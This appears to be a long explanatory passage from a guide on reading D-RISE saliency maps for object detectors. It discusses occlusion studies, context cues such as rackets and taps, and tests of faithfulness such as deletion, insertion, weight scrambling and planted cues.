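Random masks leave at least one of the three lower parts visible seven times out of eight, so hiding any particular one rarely affects the second detector. The two maps are identical after scaling, but if the person walks behind a parked car that hides everything below the waist, only one detector still finds them.

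Yamauchi and colleagues observed something similar in a detector they had deliberately biased. They trained DETR on photographs in which a small square marker sat just outside a corner of each labelled object's box. Other training photographs showed the same kinds of object with neither marker nor label, so the detector learned to treat unmarked objects as background. Its mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was 83.4% on test photographs with the marker and 34.7% without it. The detector used both the object and the marker, but in the paper's main example, an aeroplane, D-RISE highlighted only the marker, while VX-CODE highlighted both. This may be because a mask can easily hide the whole marker but usually leaves part of the aeroplane visible, which may still be enough for a detection.

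### Which body parts pedestrian detectors need

Street photographs can be used to check the average map, because cars, bins and other people often hide parts of pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, mostly joints, as visible or hidden. For each point, the researchers compared the miss rate (the share of pedestrians that the detector failed to find) when the point was hidden with the miss rate when it was visible.

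The miss rate increased most when part of the lower body was hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, it was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12.2 points higher for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points higher for eyes, ears and the nose. This order is almost the reverse of what one would expect from an average saliency map with the strongest colour on the upper body.

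The comparison is weakest for the head, because a point on the body also counts as hidden when the person's own body blocks it. When someone walks away from the camera, their eyes and nose count as hidden even though their head is in plain view. About half of the pedestrians have hidden eyes, and the detectors found people seen from behind more reliably than people facing the camera. The 4.7-point figure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if something covered the whole head.

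Joints also tend to be hidden together. A car that hides a pedestrian's ankles often hides the knees and hips too, so the figure for ankles includes some of the effect of hiding the whole lower body. A random mask seldom removes such a large connected area, which is one reason D-RISE could show the legs as dim even for a detector that does badly on pedestrians behind cars.

In some of the misses, the detector may have found the person but drawn a box that did not match the label closely enough. A detection counted only if its IoU with the labelled box was at least 0.5. If the label covers a full body 200 pixels tall and the detector's box covers only the 90 pixels above a car, the IoU is 0.45 and the person counts as missed. Extra training on pedestrian photographs made the smaller of two YOLOv12 detectors less sensitive to hidden joints. That detector may have learned to extend its boxes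 behind obstacles, or become better at recognising half-hidden people.

Miss rates were 6.8 points higher for pedestrians with straight, parallel legs than for those with legs apart or a bent knee. That fits the idea that detectors use the shape of the legs, though people standing still may also differ from walkers in their location and surroundings.

*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tests the effect of heads more directly. It groups pedestrians by whether the head is visible and tests Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD at different levels of occlusion. Detection declined in both groups as more of the body was hidden, and the paper concludes that the detectors were not biased towards visible heads. The set is small, and the reported counts are slightly inconsistent. The paper lists 582 pedestrians with a visible head and 252 with a hidden one, which add up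 to 834, but gives the total as 820.

None of these researchers made saliency maps for the same detectors and photographs, so their results can't show that the average map is wrong. But the results do make it risky to conclude that a detector doesn't need the legs because they look dim on the map.

### When the label is wrong

Strong colour inside a box labelled "person" doesn't show that the box contains a person. In the 2018 paper on RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues ran ResNet50 on a photograph of two birds. The classifier recognised a bird with full confidence, but also gave "person" a 39% probability. The RISE map for "person" showed that most of the evidence came from the bird on the left.

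If a detector made the same mistake and drew a box around that bird, its map might look exactly like a good explanation, with red on the body and blue elsewhere. The usual reading, that the detector relied on the object in the box, would be correct. The map helps by showing what the network confused with a person, but someone still has to look at the photograph to see that it is a bird.

Few people would see a person in that bird, so the example also suggests that colour on the right object doesn't imply human-like recognition. A map shows where the useful pixels are, but a red patch on a player's head could come from the face, the outline of the hair or the contrast with the court behind it. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network can learn cues that make little sense to people. A map that matches what a person would have highlighted is therefore weak evidence that the network used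 the same features as a person would.

If a label looks wrong, such as "person" on a bird, one can compute a second D-RISE map for the same box with "bird" as the target class. Comparing the two maps may show which parts of the bird favoured the wrong label. The comparison won't help if masking never changes the ratio between the two probabilities, because the class similarity is then constant in both maps. All the variation comes from the box (and the objectness score, if there is one), so the maps are identical after scaling.

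A detector can also label an object correctly but draw its box inaccurately. In one of Yamauchi and colleagues' examples, DETR correctly detected a person but extended the box over a chair. VX-CODE highlighted both the person and a towel covering the chair, while the other methods highlighted only one of them or gave noisy maps. A map with colour only on the person would not have helped a reader understand why the box was too large.

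## What high saliency on surrounding objects shows

In the map of a "person" detection, strong colour may also appear on the racket the player is holding, on a bench or on the court. The usual interpretation is that the detector used the surroundings to find the person. This may be true, but the dataset's labels, how the match score treats boxes, and the masks themselves can also produce colour there.

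### Six causes of colour outside the person

If the racket is warm in the player's map, the detector may be using it as helpful context, since somebody is usually holding a racket. It may also be using it as a spurious cue, which works on the training photographs but fails elsewhere. The racket may only help the detector place an edge of the box. A large mask cell may cover both the racket and the player's hand, giving the racket colour that belongs to the hand. With too few masks, the colour may be noise. Some warm things are also part of the object, but the labels leave them out.

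| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Make the map again with new random masks | The colour moves or disappears |
| Coarse mask cell | Use a finer grid, with more masks to match | The colour shrinks back onto the person |
| Placing the box edge | Cover the object in the original photograph | The box changes, but the class probabilities don't |
| Unlabelled part | Check where the training labels draw the outline | The warm part belongs to the object but lies outside its outline |
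| Useful context | Remove the object, then compare ordinary photographs with and without it | Removal weakens the detection, but the detector works well wherever people will use it |
| Spurious cue | As for useful context | Removal weakens the detection, and the detector often fails where the usual pairing is broken |

Covering the racket takes only one more run of the detector. If the box becomes narrower but the class probabilities stay the same, the racket only helps place the box, like the feet in the earlier example.

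If covering the racket changes nothing, the colour probably came from the masks. But the player alone may be enough for a detection, as with the "either" detector, and the racket may matter only when part of the player is hidden. The finer grid helps distinguish between these explanations.

No test on a single photograph can separate useful context from a spurious cue, because the detector does the same thing in both cases. Whether the cue helps depends on the photographs the detector is used on later. A detector that uses rackets to find players may do well at a tennis club but report people who aren't there in a sports shop with rackets on the wall.

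### The sink and its tap

When Petsiuk and colleagues averaged their maps for each class, the average map for "sink" was warm above the sink. They realised that the labels didn't count the tap as part of the sink. Most of the photographs had a tap in that position, so the detector had learned to use it.

The average map makes noise and large mask cells unlikely causes, because noise largely cancels out over many photographs and a halo from large cells would surround the sink on all sides. Whether the tap counts as "context" depends on how people drew the outlines. If they had included taps, the same detector's colour would have fallen on the object.

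Ski poles are a less clear case because they are separate objects that accompany skis. Petsiuk and colleagues show that a detector used the poles to detect skis. In another of their examples, a detector mistook a television for a microwave. They compared the maps for the two labels and attributed the error to the surroundings. Pasting the television into a picture of a different room would have tested that explanation directly.

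### Skis, surfboards and a baseball glove

Microsoft's guide raises the same question about objects that people use. In its maps, colour appears on the skier's legs for skis, on the water for a surfboard, and on the player for a tennis racket. Microsoft suggests that the detector may have become biased because these objects appear together so often.

The legs are the hardest of these to interpret because they stand on the skis. A box around two skis at an angle will often contain the boots and part of the legs. If the dashboard uses the package's default grid, a single mask cell could cover a boot, a shin and a long section of ski, so the first test should use a finer grid. If the legs still show warm colours, covering them while leaving the skis visible would show whether the legs affect the box, the label or both.

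Large cells in the saliency map can explain colour on the water right beside the surfboard, but not colour far away from it. Water isn't one of COCO's 80 object classes, so there is no outline for cutting it out of the image. The natural way to test whether the detector relies on the water is to put the surfboard and surfer on another background. If the detector then misses the surfboard, it will also tend to miss boards on car roofs.

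Microsoft interprets the guide's two tennis maps by different standards, although both show magenta on the target and another colour on the second object. It concludes from the player's map that the racket contributed less, but suspects a bias in the racket's map. The reasons to worry more about the racket come from what is known about rackets and people, and can't be inferred from the colours.

The guide illustrates what such a bias might do with a photograph of a pair of skis on a wall, with nobody nearby. The detector's top detection was a surfboard, and the strongest colour in the map for that detection was on only one of the skis. Microsoft gives this as the reason for the mistake. Microsoft later says the detector cannot detect skis without a person and recommends training it on more photographs of skis alone.

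The map explains why the detector reported a surfboard, and a single ski does look rather like one. It can't show that a person would have helped. Skis on a wall also lack snow and may hang upright, and orientation alone can make a large difference. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) reports that when objects in COCO photographs were rotated without changing the background, five detectors missed 94% more of them on average. One could paste a skier into the photograph, or turn the skis, and see which change restores the right label. A second D-RISE map, with "skis" as the target class, would show whether the detector had found any evidence for skis.

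In the guide's last example, the detector missed a baseball glove, and the glove's map had its strongest colour on a nearby ball. Microsoft suggests that the detector may have confused the two because they were so close. A shared mask cell is also a likely explanation, for the same reason.

The dashboard can also compare the detector's accuracy on different groups of photographs. Microsoft compares photographs of people with skis or surfboards to photographs of people with bats or rackets, and finds that the detector does better on the first group. But both groups include equipment, so this comparison can't show whether the detector relies on equipment to detect people. Testing whether it relies on rackets, for example, would require comparing people with rackets to people without them, using far more photographs than the handful in the guide.

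### Why the racket may need the player

The two tennis maps can differ without either being wrong, because a detector may use the player to find the racket but not need the racket to find the player.

Figures from Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, help to explain why. This is the study that Microsoft's guide recommends to readers who want to know more about such patterns. In COCO, 3% of the images contain a tennis racket, 54% contain a person, and 99% of the images with a racket also contain a person. Out of 10,000 images, that would be:

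| | Person | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Racket | 297 | 3 |
| No racket | 5,103 | 4,597 |

If there is no person in the image, the chance of a racket is 3 in 4,600. A model can therefore reject almost anything racket-like when it finds nobody nearby, and on COCO it will rarely be wrong. If there is no racket, 5,103 of 9,700 images still contain a person, or 53%, which is almost the same as the overall figure. A missing racket is thus no reason to doubt that there is a person. (A visible racket is strong evidence for a person, so it could still help the detector find a player who is half hidden.)

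An object's size probably also affects how much a network relies on its surroundings. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) studied networks that search a collection for objects of the same class. When they greyed out everything except the object, ten networks kept an average of 80% of their original accuracy for the largest third of the objects, but only 20% for the smallest third. A player is usually much bigger than a racket, so one would expect a detector to rely more on the surroundings for the racket, although the networks in this study were not detectors.

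Researchers have used this dependence on purpose. *Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection* (2015) treats a detected person as a cue for finding things that people carry or wear. A model that used more general local scene context did as well or better on those objects, so the person may be a proxy for other nearby cues.

*Visual Jenga* (2025) measures which of two objects in a photograph depends on the other. It removes each object in turn and has a generative model fill the hole. If many different things could plausibly go there, the rest of the scene doesn't require the missing object. The method describes what is usual in photographs, which may differ from what a detector has learned.

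Plumb and colleagues give good reasons not to infer what a model relies on from such statistics alone. One has to change the photographs to find out. In their experiments, an image classifier relied on people to recognise toothbrushes, although people are no more common in photographs with a toothbrush than in those without one. In other experiments, they made 13 pairs of objects appear together almost always during training. For 5 of the pairs, the classifiers' accuracy hardly fell when the objects no longer appeared together.

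### Removing the player from the photograph

Plumb and colleagues started with photographs containing both a racket and a person. They covered the people with grey boxes, avoiding the racket, and checked whether the model's prediction about the racket changed. In a variation, they removed only the pixels inside a person's outline and used another network to fill the gap with plausible background. To add a person or a racket, they cut one out of another photograph and pasted it in.

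They measured reliance as the share of photographs in which the model's answer about one object changed when they hid another. Hiding the people changed the answer about the racket in 63% of photographs. Grey boxes are unusual and could change a model's answer on their own, but across roughly 2,700 pairs of objects, hiding one changed the answer about the other only 10% of the time on average. Rackets and people were among only 29 pairs where this happened at least 40% of the time.

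Ordinary photographs suggest the same thing. The model was right about 86.6% of the photographs with a racket and a person, but only 41.2% of those with a racket and no person. It also reported nonexistent rackets only in photographs with a person. Rackets without players may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as being in a bag. The edited photographs help here because only the person changes.

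All the models in the study were image classifiers built on a small network called ResNet18. Although the paper describes them as "detecting" rackets, they only decide whether a photograph contains one, which they can guess from a player in white on a tennis court. A detector also has to locate the racket, so the player alone isn't enough. The 63% therefore can't be applied to the detector in Microsoft's guide. The same test would be easy to run on that detector, by hiding the player and checking whether the detector still draws a box around the racket.

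To repair the model, Plumb and colleagues changed its training photographs so that a person was no longer evidence for a racket. Their method, SPIRE, adds δ photographs of rackets with the people removed, and the same number of photographs of people with the rackets removed. It chooses δ to make rackets equally common with and without people:

B / (B + P + δ) = (R + δ) / (R + N + δ)

B is the number of photographs with both a person and a racket, P with only a person, R with only a racket, and N with neither. If δ photographs are added to each of P and R, the equation for the 10,000 photographs in the table is 297 / (5,400 + δ) = (3 + δ) / (4,600 + δ), so δ is about 252. Rackets then appear in 5.3% of the photographs whether or not there is a person.

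Removing rackets as well as people is also meant to stop the model from learning that a grey box means a racket, which could happen if grey boxes appeared only in photographs with a racket.

The repair helped slightly. The table gives average precision in percent, first for rackets and then for larger sets of classes. In the "balanced" tests, Plumb and colleagues weighted the photographs as if the other object appeared in half of them, so that it didn't help in guessing the answer.

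| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rackets, ordinary COCO photographs | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Rackets, balanced | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| All classes, ordinary COCO photographs | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| The 29 pairs, balanced | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel, photographs of objects in unusual situations | 38.9 | 41.3 |

For rackets, the gap in accuracy between photographs with and without people shrank by 31%, averaged over different model thresholds. The small loss in accuracy on ordinary photographs is expected, because a player in a COCO photograph is a good clue that a racket is present.

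### Weak colour can hide context

An object with weak colour can still matter to the detection. In a photograph shown by Plumb and colleagues, the saliency map for "tennis racket" gave the impression that the model wasn't relying on the player. But when they removed the player, the model no longer found the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, the model still reported one.

That was a gradient map of a classifier. D-RISE might have done better on the same photograph, but it can also give low values to context that matters.

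The colours are relative to the strongest pixel in the map. Suppose a detector reports a distant player with a confidence of 0.55, of which the player contributes 0.45 and the racket 0.10. If each occupies one mask cell, the racket is less than a quarter of the way up the colour scale. But if the detector only reports objects with a confidence of at least 0.5, it would not report the player if the racket were hidden.

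A scene can also spread its influence over a large area. Suppose that on a 16 by 16 grid, the player takes up 20 cells that together contribute 0.4 to the match score, or 0.02 each. The court and the stands take up 200 cells that also contribute 0.4 together, or 0.002 each. On a colour scale where the player's cells have a value of 1, the background cells have a value of 0.1 and look almost irrelevant, although removing the whole background would lower the score as much as removing the player.

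The background can be completely absent from the map even when the detector relies on it. If any visible patch of court is enough for the detector to use the setting, random masks will almost never remove the cue, because they would have to hide every patch at once. Each patch then has a value close to 0, even though replacing the whole court might make the detector miss the player.

Surrounding objects can also lower a model's confidence in a detection. Plumb and colleagues found that their classifier had learned to treat a cat as evidence that there was no tie. On a D-RISE map, such an object could get the coldest colour, like the spectator's arm in the earlier example, so the model may respond strongly to the coldest part of a map.

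### Detectors on new backgrounds

To test how much the whole setting matters, Zlotnikov and colleagues cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into other scenes. Each photograph contained a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, and the new scenes had no detectable objects of their own. The researchers blended the edges and adjusted the brightness to make the joins less obvious. Missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, the least affected of the five detectors, and by 227% for Faster R-CNN. False detections became rarer.

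These figures combine all 30 classes, so they can't be read as results for people. With plain coloured backgrounds, the average increase was only 13%, but those tests used all the photographs and kept every labelled object, so a tennis player's racket, for example, would have stayed in the image.

A detector might fail on a pasted object just because it looks pasted, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted the objects in unedited COCO photographs by how often their class appears in that type of scene. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29% to 66% more of the objects in the least typical scenes and 8% to 23% more in the most typical ones. For the most typical scenes, the paper suggests that detectors become tuned to a narrow range of lighting, scale and position. But the comparison doesn't rule out that differences in object size or visibility contributed to these results.

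When detectors failed on a new background, they usually lost the candidate box altogether. In the least suitable scenes, the share of objects with any reasonably placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Saliency maps normally explain detections that exist, so someone who checks a detector by browsing its maps won't see the people it missed because of the background.

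Street scenes provide some evidence on people in particular. In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) pasted the people and vehicles from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, onto random backgrounds. Mean average precision fell from 65.4% to 43.1% for a detector built on ResNet-50, and from 70.1% to 50.7% for ALDI++, a detector trained to cope with new conditions.

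They also used a version of the F1 score to compare each class's detections before and after changing the background. The ResNet-50 detector scored 0.70 for people, 0.85 for cars and 0.36 for trains, so detecting people depended on the street background less than detecting trains did, but more than detecting cars. The test may underestimate the effect of context because the pedestrians still had their usual cars and bicycles around them.

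Son and colleagues then changed how the network summarises neighbouring pixels, so that it no longer mixed objects with background at that stage. The score for people rose to 0.82. This change requires the correct outlines of all the objects, even when the network is in use, so the result is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical fix.

Some detectors depend less on an object's surroundings. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers placed 44 seals into 15 new environments each, including offices and city streets. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 resulting images, or 6.4%. It did worst on beaches, where it missed 32%, and almost never missed a seal in an office. Seals are normally found on beaches, so it probably missed them there because sand and rocks made them harder to see. Changing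 the background can affect how visible an object is as well as what surrounds it.

Seeing more background doesn't always improve detection. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) tested this by gradually revealing the background around each object. Faster R-CNN and YOLO both did best with about 100 pixels visible on each side. Three-quarters of the classes did better with some of the background than with all of it.

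Removing context also means putting something in its place. When the networks Meivar and Avidan studied failed on an object surrounded by grey, they tended to match it to objects on plain backgrounds, because their representation of the object included the grey. D-RISE surrounds the visible parts of a photograph with black, so its values also reflect how a detector responds to the black.

### The share of saliency inside the person

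Instead of judging the colours by eye, one can add up the saliency values and calculate how much of the total lies on the person:

share = (sum of the values inside the person's outline) / (sum of all values in the map)

Researchers often use the box instead of the outline and call the measure the energy-based pointing game. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, treats a higher share as a sign of greater focus on the object and a more faithful explanation. For a tennis player, the outline is better because the box may include part of the racket.

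The share does account for faint colour spread over a large area. In the court and stands example, the background looked almost irrelevant, but the player's share is only 50%. But the measure still has serious weaknesses.

It depends heavily on how the software processes the values. In the four-cell example, the player consists of the upper body and the legs:

| Values used | Share on the player |
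|---|---|
| Average match scores, before subtracting the overall mean | 57.5% |
| After subtracting the mean | 87.5% |
| After min–max scaling, with the spectator's arm included | 75% |

The share of saliency on the person also rises with the person's size. If a map had the same value everywhere, this share would equal the fraction of the photograph that the person covers. The standing person in the earlier examples has a box covering 20,000 of 307,200 pixels, so the share would be at most 6.5%, but for a portrait it would be perhaps 70%. Readers should therefore compare the share with the person's area before calling it high or low.

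The share of saliency inside the box also varies widely between explanation methods. *G-CAME* (2023) reports more than 65% for its own method and 18.4% for D-RISE. It attributes the difference to noise in the D-RISE maps, though a positive baseline across the whole photograph could have the same effect. Yet the highest point of the D-RISE map was inside the box 86% of the time. A map can easily have its strongest colour on the person and most of its total saliency elsewhere.

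The player's share can be close to 100% even if the detector needs some background. When any patch of court would have been enough, the map gives the background almost no value. A low share isn't necessarily a fault in the map. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that measures of this kind assume the model uses only the object, so they penalise a map for correctly showing that the model uses something else. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) makes a similar point about checking whether the highest value lies on the object. The cases that fail this check may be the most informative, because they can reveal that a model is using the background.

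## Whether the map reflects what the detector uses

We know exactly what the invented detectors in the earlier examples use, so we can tell whether their maps are right. Because nobody knows this about a real detector, researchers have to test a map's faithfulness (how well it agrees with what the detector uses) indirectly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, strictly defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no other regions. Each of the usual tests checks only part of this definition.

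### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the target object and a miss otherwise. A method's score is its share of hits over many detections. Some researchers count any point inside the object's box as a hit, while others require the point to fall inside the object's outline.

A high score shows that the strongest colour is usually on the object. It gives little information about the detector, because the test never checks how the detector behaves. A program that painted a magenta spot in the middle of every target box would score 100% on boxes without running the detector.

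Like the share of saliency inside the person, the pointing game penalises a map for correctly highlighting context. A map with its highest value on a sink's tap counts as a miss, even if the detector finds sinks mainly by their taps.

### Deletion and insertion

Two other tests do run the detector. In the deletion test, software removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those ranked highest on the map, and records the score as it falls. In the insertion test, it starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. The result of each test is the average score over the whole run, known as the area under the curve. A good map should give a low deletion result, because the score drops early, and a high insertion result, because the score rises early.

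For example, the four-cell tennis player's match score is 0.5 for the upper body plus 0.2 for the legs and 0.1 for the racket. Removing the cells in the correct order takes the score from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. If we join these points with straight lines, the area under them is 0.20. Adding the cells in the same order gives an insertion result of 0.60.

If a map wrongly ranks the racket above the legs, the deletion result rises only to 0.225 and the insertion result falls only to 0.575. So a map can exaggerate the racket's importance and still score nearly as well as a perfect one.

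The tests also use only the order of the pixels. A map with values of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 gets the same results as one with 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, although the racket would be yellow in the first and magenta in the second on Microsoft's colour scale. Passing therefore supports the claim that highly ranked pixels matter more than low-ranked ones, but not any claim about how much more.

The shape of a map can also affect its results. A grainy map may do well at deletion because removing scattered pixels can disrupt a network the way an adversarial attack does, even if those pixels carry little information about the object. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which tests maps for networks that outline objects, found that insertion tended to favour broader maps instead and ranked the methods differently from deletion. It therefore doesn't rank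 methods by insertion alone.

Researchers also disagree about which score to track. Petsiuk and colleagues use D-RISE's match score. *Explaining What Machines See* gives a different formula, in which CS is the confidence score:

score = IoU × (CS after removal / CS before removal)

In the earlier Faster R-CNN example, confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.3 but the match score did not change. If the box stayed in place, this formula would give 0.33. *EIVE* (2026), which tests maps for four DETR-family detectors, draws separate curves for class confidence and box position. It measures position against the dataset's labelled box, so a detector whose original box was poor starts from a lower score. Because of such differences in scoring, deletion results from different papers are often not comparable.

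### What D-RISE scored

Petsiuk and colleagues ran all three tests on every detection YOLOv3 made in COCO's 2017 validation images and presented the results at a conference in 2021. Those results are now mainly of historical interest because both the detector and the competing methods are old.

| Method | Pointing game, boxes | Pointing game, outlines | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
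|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE came first in every column, but its lead over gradients in deletion is tiny, even though the two methods' maps look very different. A score that started at 0.8 and fell steadily would have to reach zero after about 11% of the pixels were removed to give D-RISE's result, and after about 12% to give the gradient result. Yet the gradient maps missed the object's box more than a quarter of the time. These maps are grainy, so the deletion test removes scattered pixels, which may explain their good result.

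The comparison also favours D-RISE. Its values estimate how hiding pixels affects the match score, and the deletion and insertion tests measure that score as pixels are removed or restored. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps explained only the class probability, but their test results also depended on the position of the box.

Newer results come from Gu and colleagues, who included D-RISE in their tests of PhaseWin. For objects in COCO that Grounding DINO detected correctly, they report:

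| Method | Pointing game | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.175 | 0.153 | 0.244 |
| ODAM | 0.543 | 0.052 | 0.310 |
| D-RISE | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0.441 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 0.989 | 0.041 | 0.514 |
| Greedy search, 100 regions | 0.989 | 0.038 | 0.546 |

D-RISE still performs well for an older method. It scores slightly better than PhaseWin on deletion, although both search methods score clearly better on insertion. The highest point of a D-RISE map lay on the object 95% of the time, but only 18.5% of the map's total value fell on it. The search methods had similar shares, so a low share isn't unique to methods that use random masks.

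Gu and colleagues also reported the results for class and position separately. When they removed regions in the order D-RISE ranked them, the class score averaged 0.09 over the run and the IoU averaged 0.36. The detector therefore kept placing a box roughly where the object had been, even after its class score had dropped sharply.

On Florence-2, D-RISE nearly matched greedy search at insertion (0.748 against 0.768) but did much worse at deletion (0.097 against 0.055). On RefCOCO, where a sentence describes the object to find, the deletion scores were 0.351 and 0.116. So D-RISE often found regions from which Florence-2 could locate the object, but the model could still find it without them. This fits with random masks handling redundant parts poorly.

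The search methods maximise the score F, which combines almost the same two things the tests measure, so their better results are not independent evidence that their colours reflect how the detector works on the intact photograph. The results do show that the searches optimise well, and the maps are useful to anyone who wants to know which regions are enough for a detection.

### Scrambling the detector's weights

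A saliency map can also look convincing because it traces the edges in the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some maps looked strikingly similar to that output, although an edge detector uses no information about any neural network.

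One way to test whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned is to replace the network's learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones and make the map again. This removes everything the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change a great deal.

In the main experiments, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers of image classifiers one at a time, from the output back to the input. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backwards, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation result by a Grad-CAM map, did too.

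Integrated Gradients adds up gradients while the image fades in from a blank one. With several of the network's layers scrambled, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but values had switched between positive and negative almost at random. A viewer could easily have missed the change if software had coloured the map by the size of each value and ignored its sign.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomly scrambled the labels instead of the weights. They trained networks on these labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. On new images, the networks did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

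*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the weight test to detectors trained on COCO. The researchers judged 15 detections by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map from the scrambled detector still resembled an edge drawing or still highlighted only the target object. Each criterion added or subtracted 1, and a combination that did well on any of them got a bonus of 1, so the highest possible score was 7.

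| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. The table supports this, but guided backpropagation got the top score because it behaves like the plain gradient method on EfficientDet-D0. The two methods differ only in how they treat one kind of unit, called a ReLU, and that detector has none. The plain gradient method had already passed the 2018 test.

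The result for Faster R-CNN is unclear because the paper's text says that all the methods pass, while its figure captions say that Faster R-CNN fails. Scrambling this detector filled the maps with a checkerboard pattern. For the two versions of guided backpropagation, this pattern kept the measured similarity high even though the maps no longer highlighted the same places. Because the study used 15 images and a scoring scheme based on visual judgement, it is better evidence that the test needs repeating for each detector than for any particular ranking. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that sensitivity also varied between classes, so a method that passes for "person" may not pass for "kite".

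Their study did not include D-RISE, but Petsiuk and colleagues ran the weight test on it and report that the maps became unintelligible. This is expected, because D-RISE builds its maps from random masks, and the photograph can affect a map only through the detector's output. If a scrambled detector returns nearly the same useless boxes for every masked copy, the map shows only the chance pattern of the masks.

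The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even a naive method should satisfy. A map that only traces edges would fail. But a map could still pass while leaving out half of what the detector uses, or while highlighting background that the detector ignores.

Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. When a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a scrambled one may both produce maps of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. In the paper's experiments, each image contained several objects, and networks were trained to use only one of them, for instance a digit but not the shape beside it. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its maps highlighted the object that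 determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network.

### Planting a cue

A more direct way to test a map is to use a detector trained to rely on a known feature. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a top corner of the object's box in every COCO image that contained a fire hydrant or a stop sign. For hydrants, the dot was blue and at the top left. They then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data.

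On ordinary photographs without dots, the detector's average precision was 11% below its usual level for hydrants and 13% below for stop signs. It did not fall for other classes. The detector had therefore learned to use the dots, but it could still find most hydrants without them.

Petsiuk and colleagues then moved the dots. In one photograph, a dot placed well away from the hydrant made the detector report a second hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map for that false detection highlighted the dot. When a dot was inside the true box, the detector drew a narrower box, so the dot also affected position. The average map for hydrants had a clear warm spot at its top left corner, which a developer who knew nothing about the dots could have noticed and investigated.

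In another case, the detector labelled a real hydrant as a bottle when the dot was moved. According to the figure caption, the dot caused the error, but according to the paper's text, the top of the hydrant resembled a bottle top. A map can therefore be consistent with two explanations even when the cue was planted. Removing the dot from that photograph would have been a simple way to choose between them.

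The experiment shows that D-RISE can find a small, distinct cue that has a large effect. Petsiuk and colleagues show examples and an average map, but do not count how often single maps found the dot. The experiment also tests only whether the map shows the planted cue, not whether it shows everything else the detector uses. In a similar experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues, D-RISE highlighted the marker but missed the aeroplane, which the detector also used.

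### Photographs full of black squares

All masking methods assume that if hiding a region weakens the match, the detector relies on that region in the intact photograph. This is the fourth step in the usual reading of a person detection. A D-RISE copy with half its area blacked out in blocks is unlike any image in COCO, so the detector's training did not prepare it to handle such an image sensibly.

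The black areas distort the map when their effect depends on where they fall. If they lowered the match score equally in all copies, subtracting the average score would remove the effect. But suppose a hidden cell of background touches a skier's shoulder. Against white snow, the detector may treat the black square as part of a dark jacket and stretch the box to include it. The IoU then falls, and the map gives that patch of snow a higher value, although the snow did not affect the detection in the original photograph. On a ski slope at night, the same square might blend in and have no effect.

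Gu and colleagues, in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write the masked image in a form that makes the choice of filling explicit:

x_S = m(S) ⊙ x + (1 − m(S)) ⊙ x₀

Here x is the photograph, m(S) is a mask that is 1 on the visible regions S and 0 elsewhere, and x₀ is a baseline image that supplies the hidden pixels. D-RISE multiplies the photograph by the mask and adds nothing, so its x₀ is zero everywhere. Zero usually means black, but if the software has already subtracted the average colour of the training images, as many detectors require, zero means that average colour. Two programs can therefore use the same masks and detector but fill the hidden regions with different colours.

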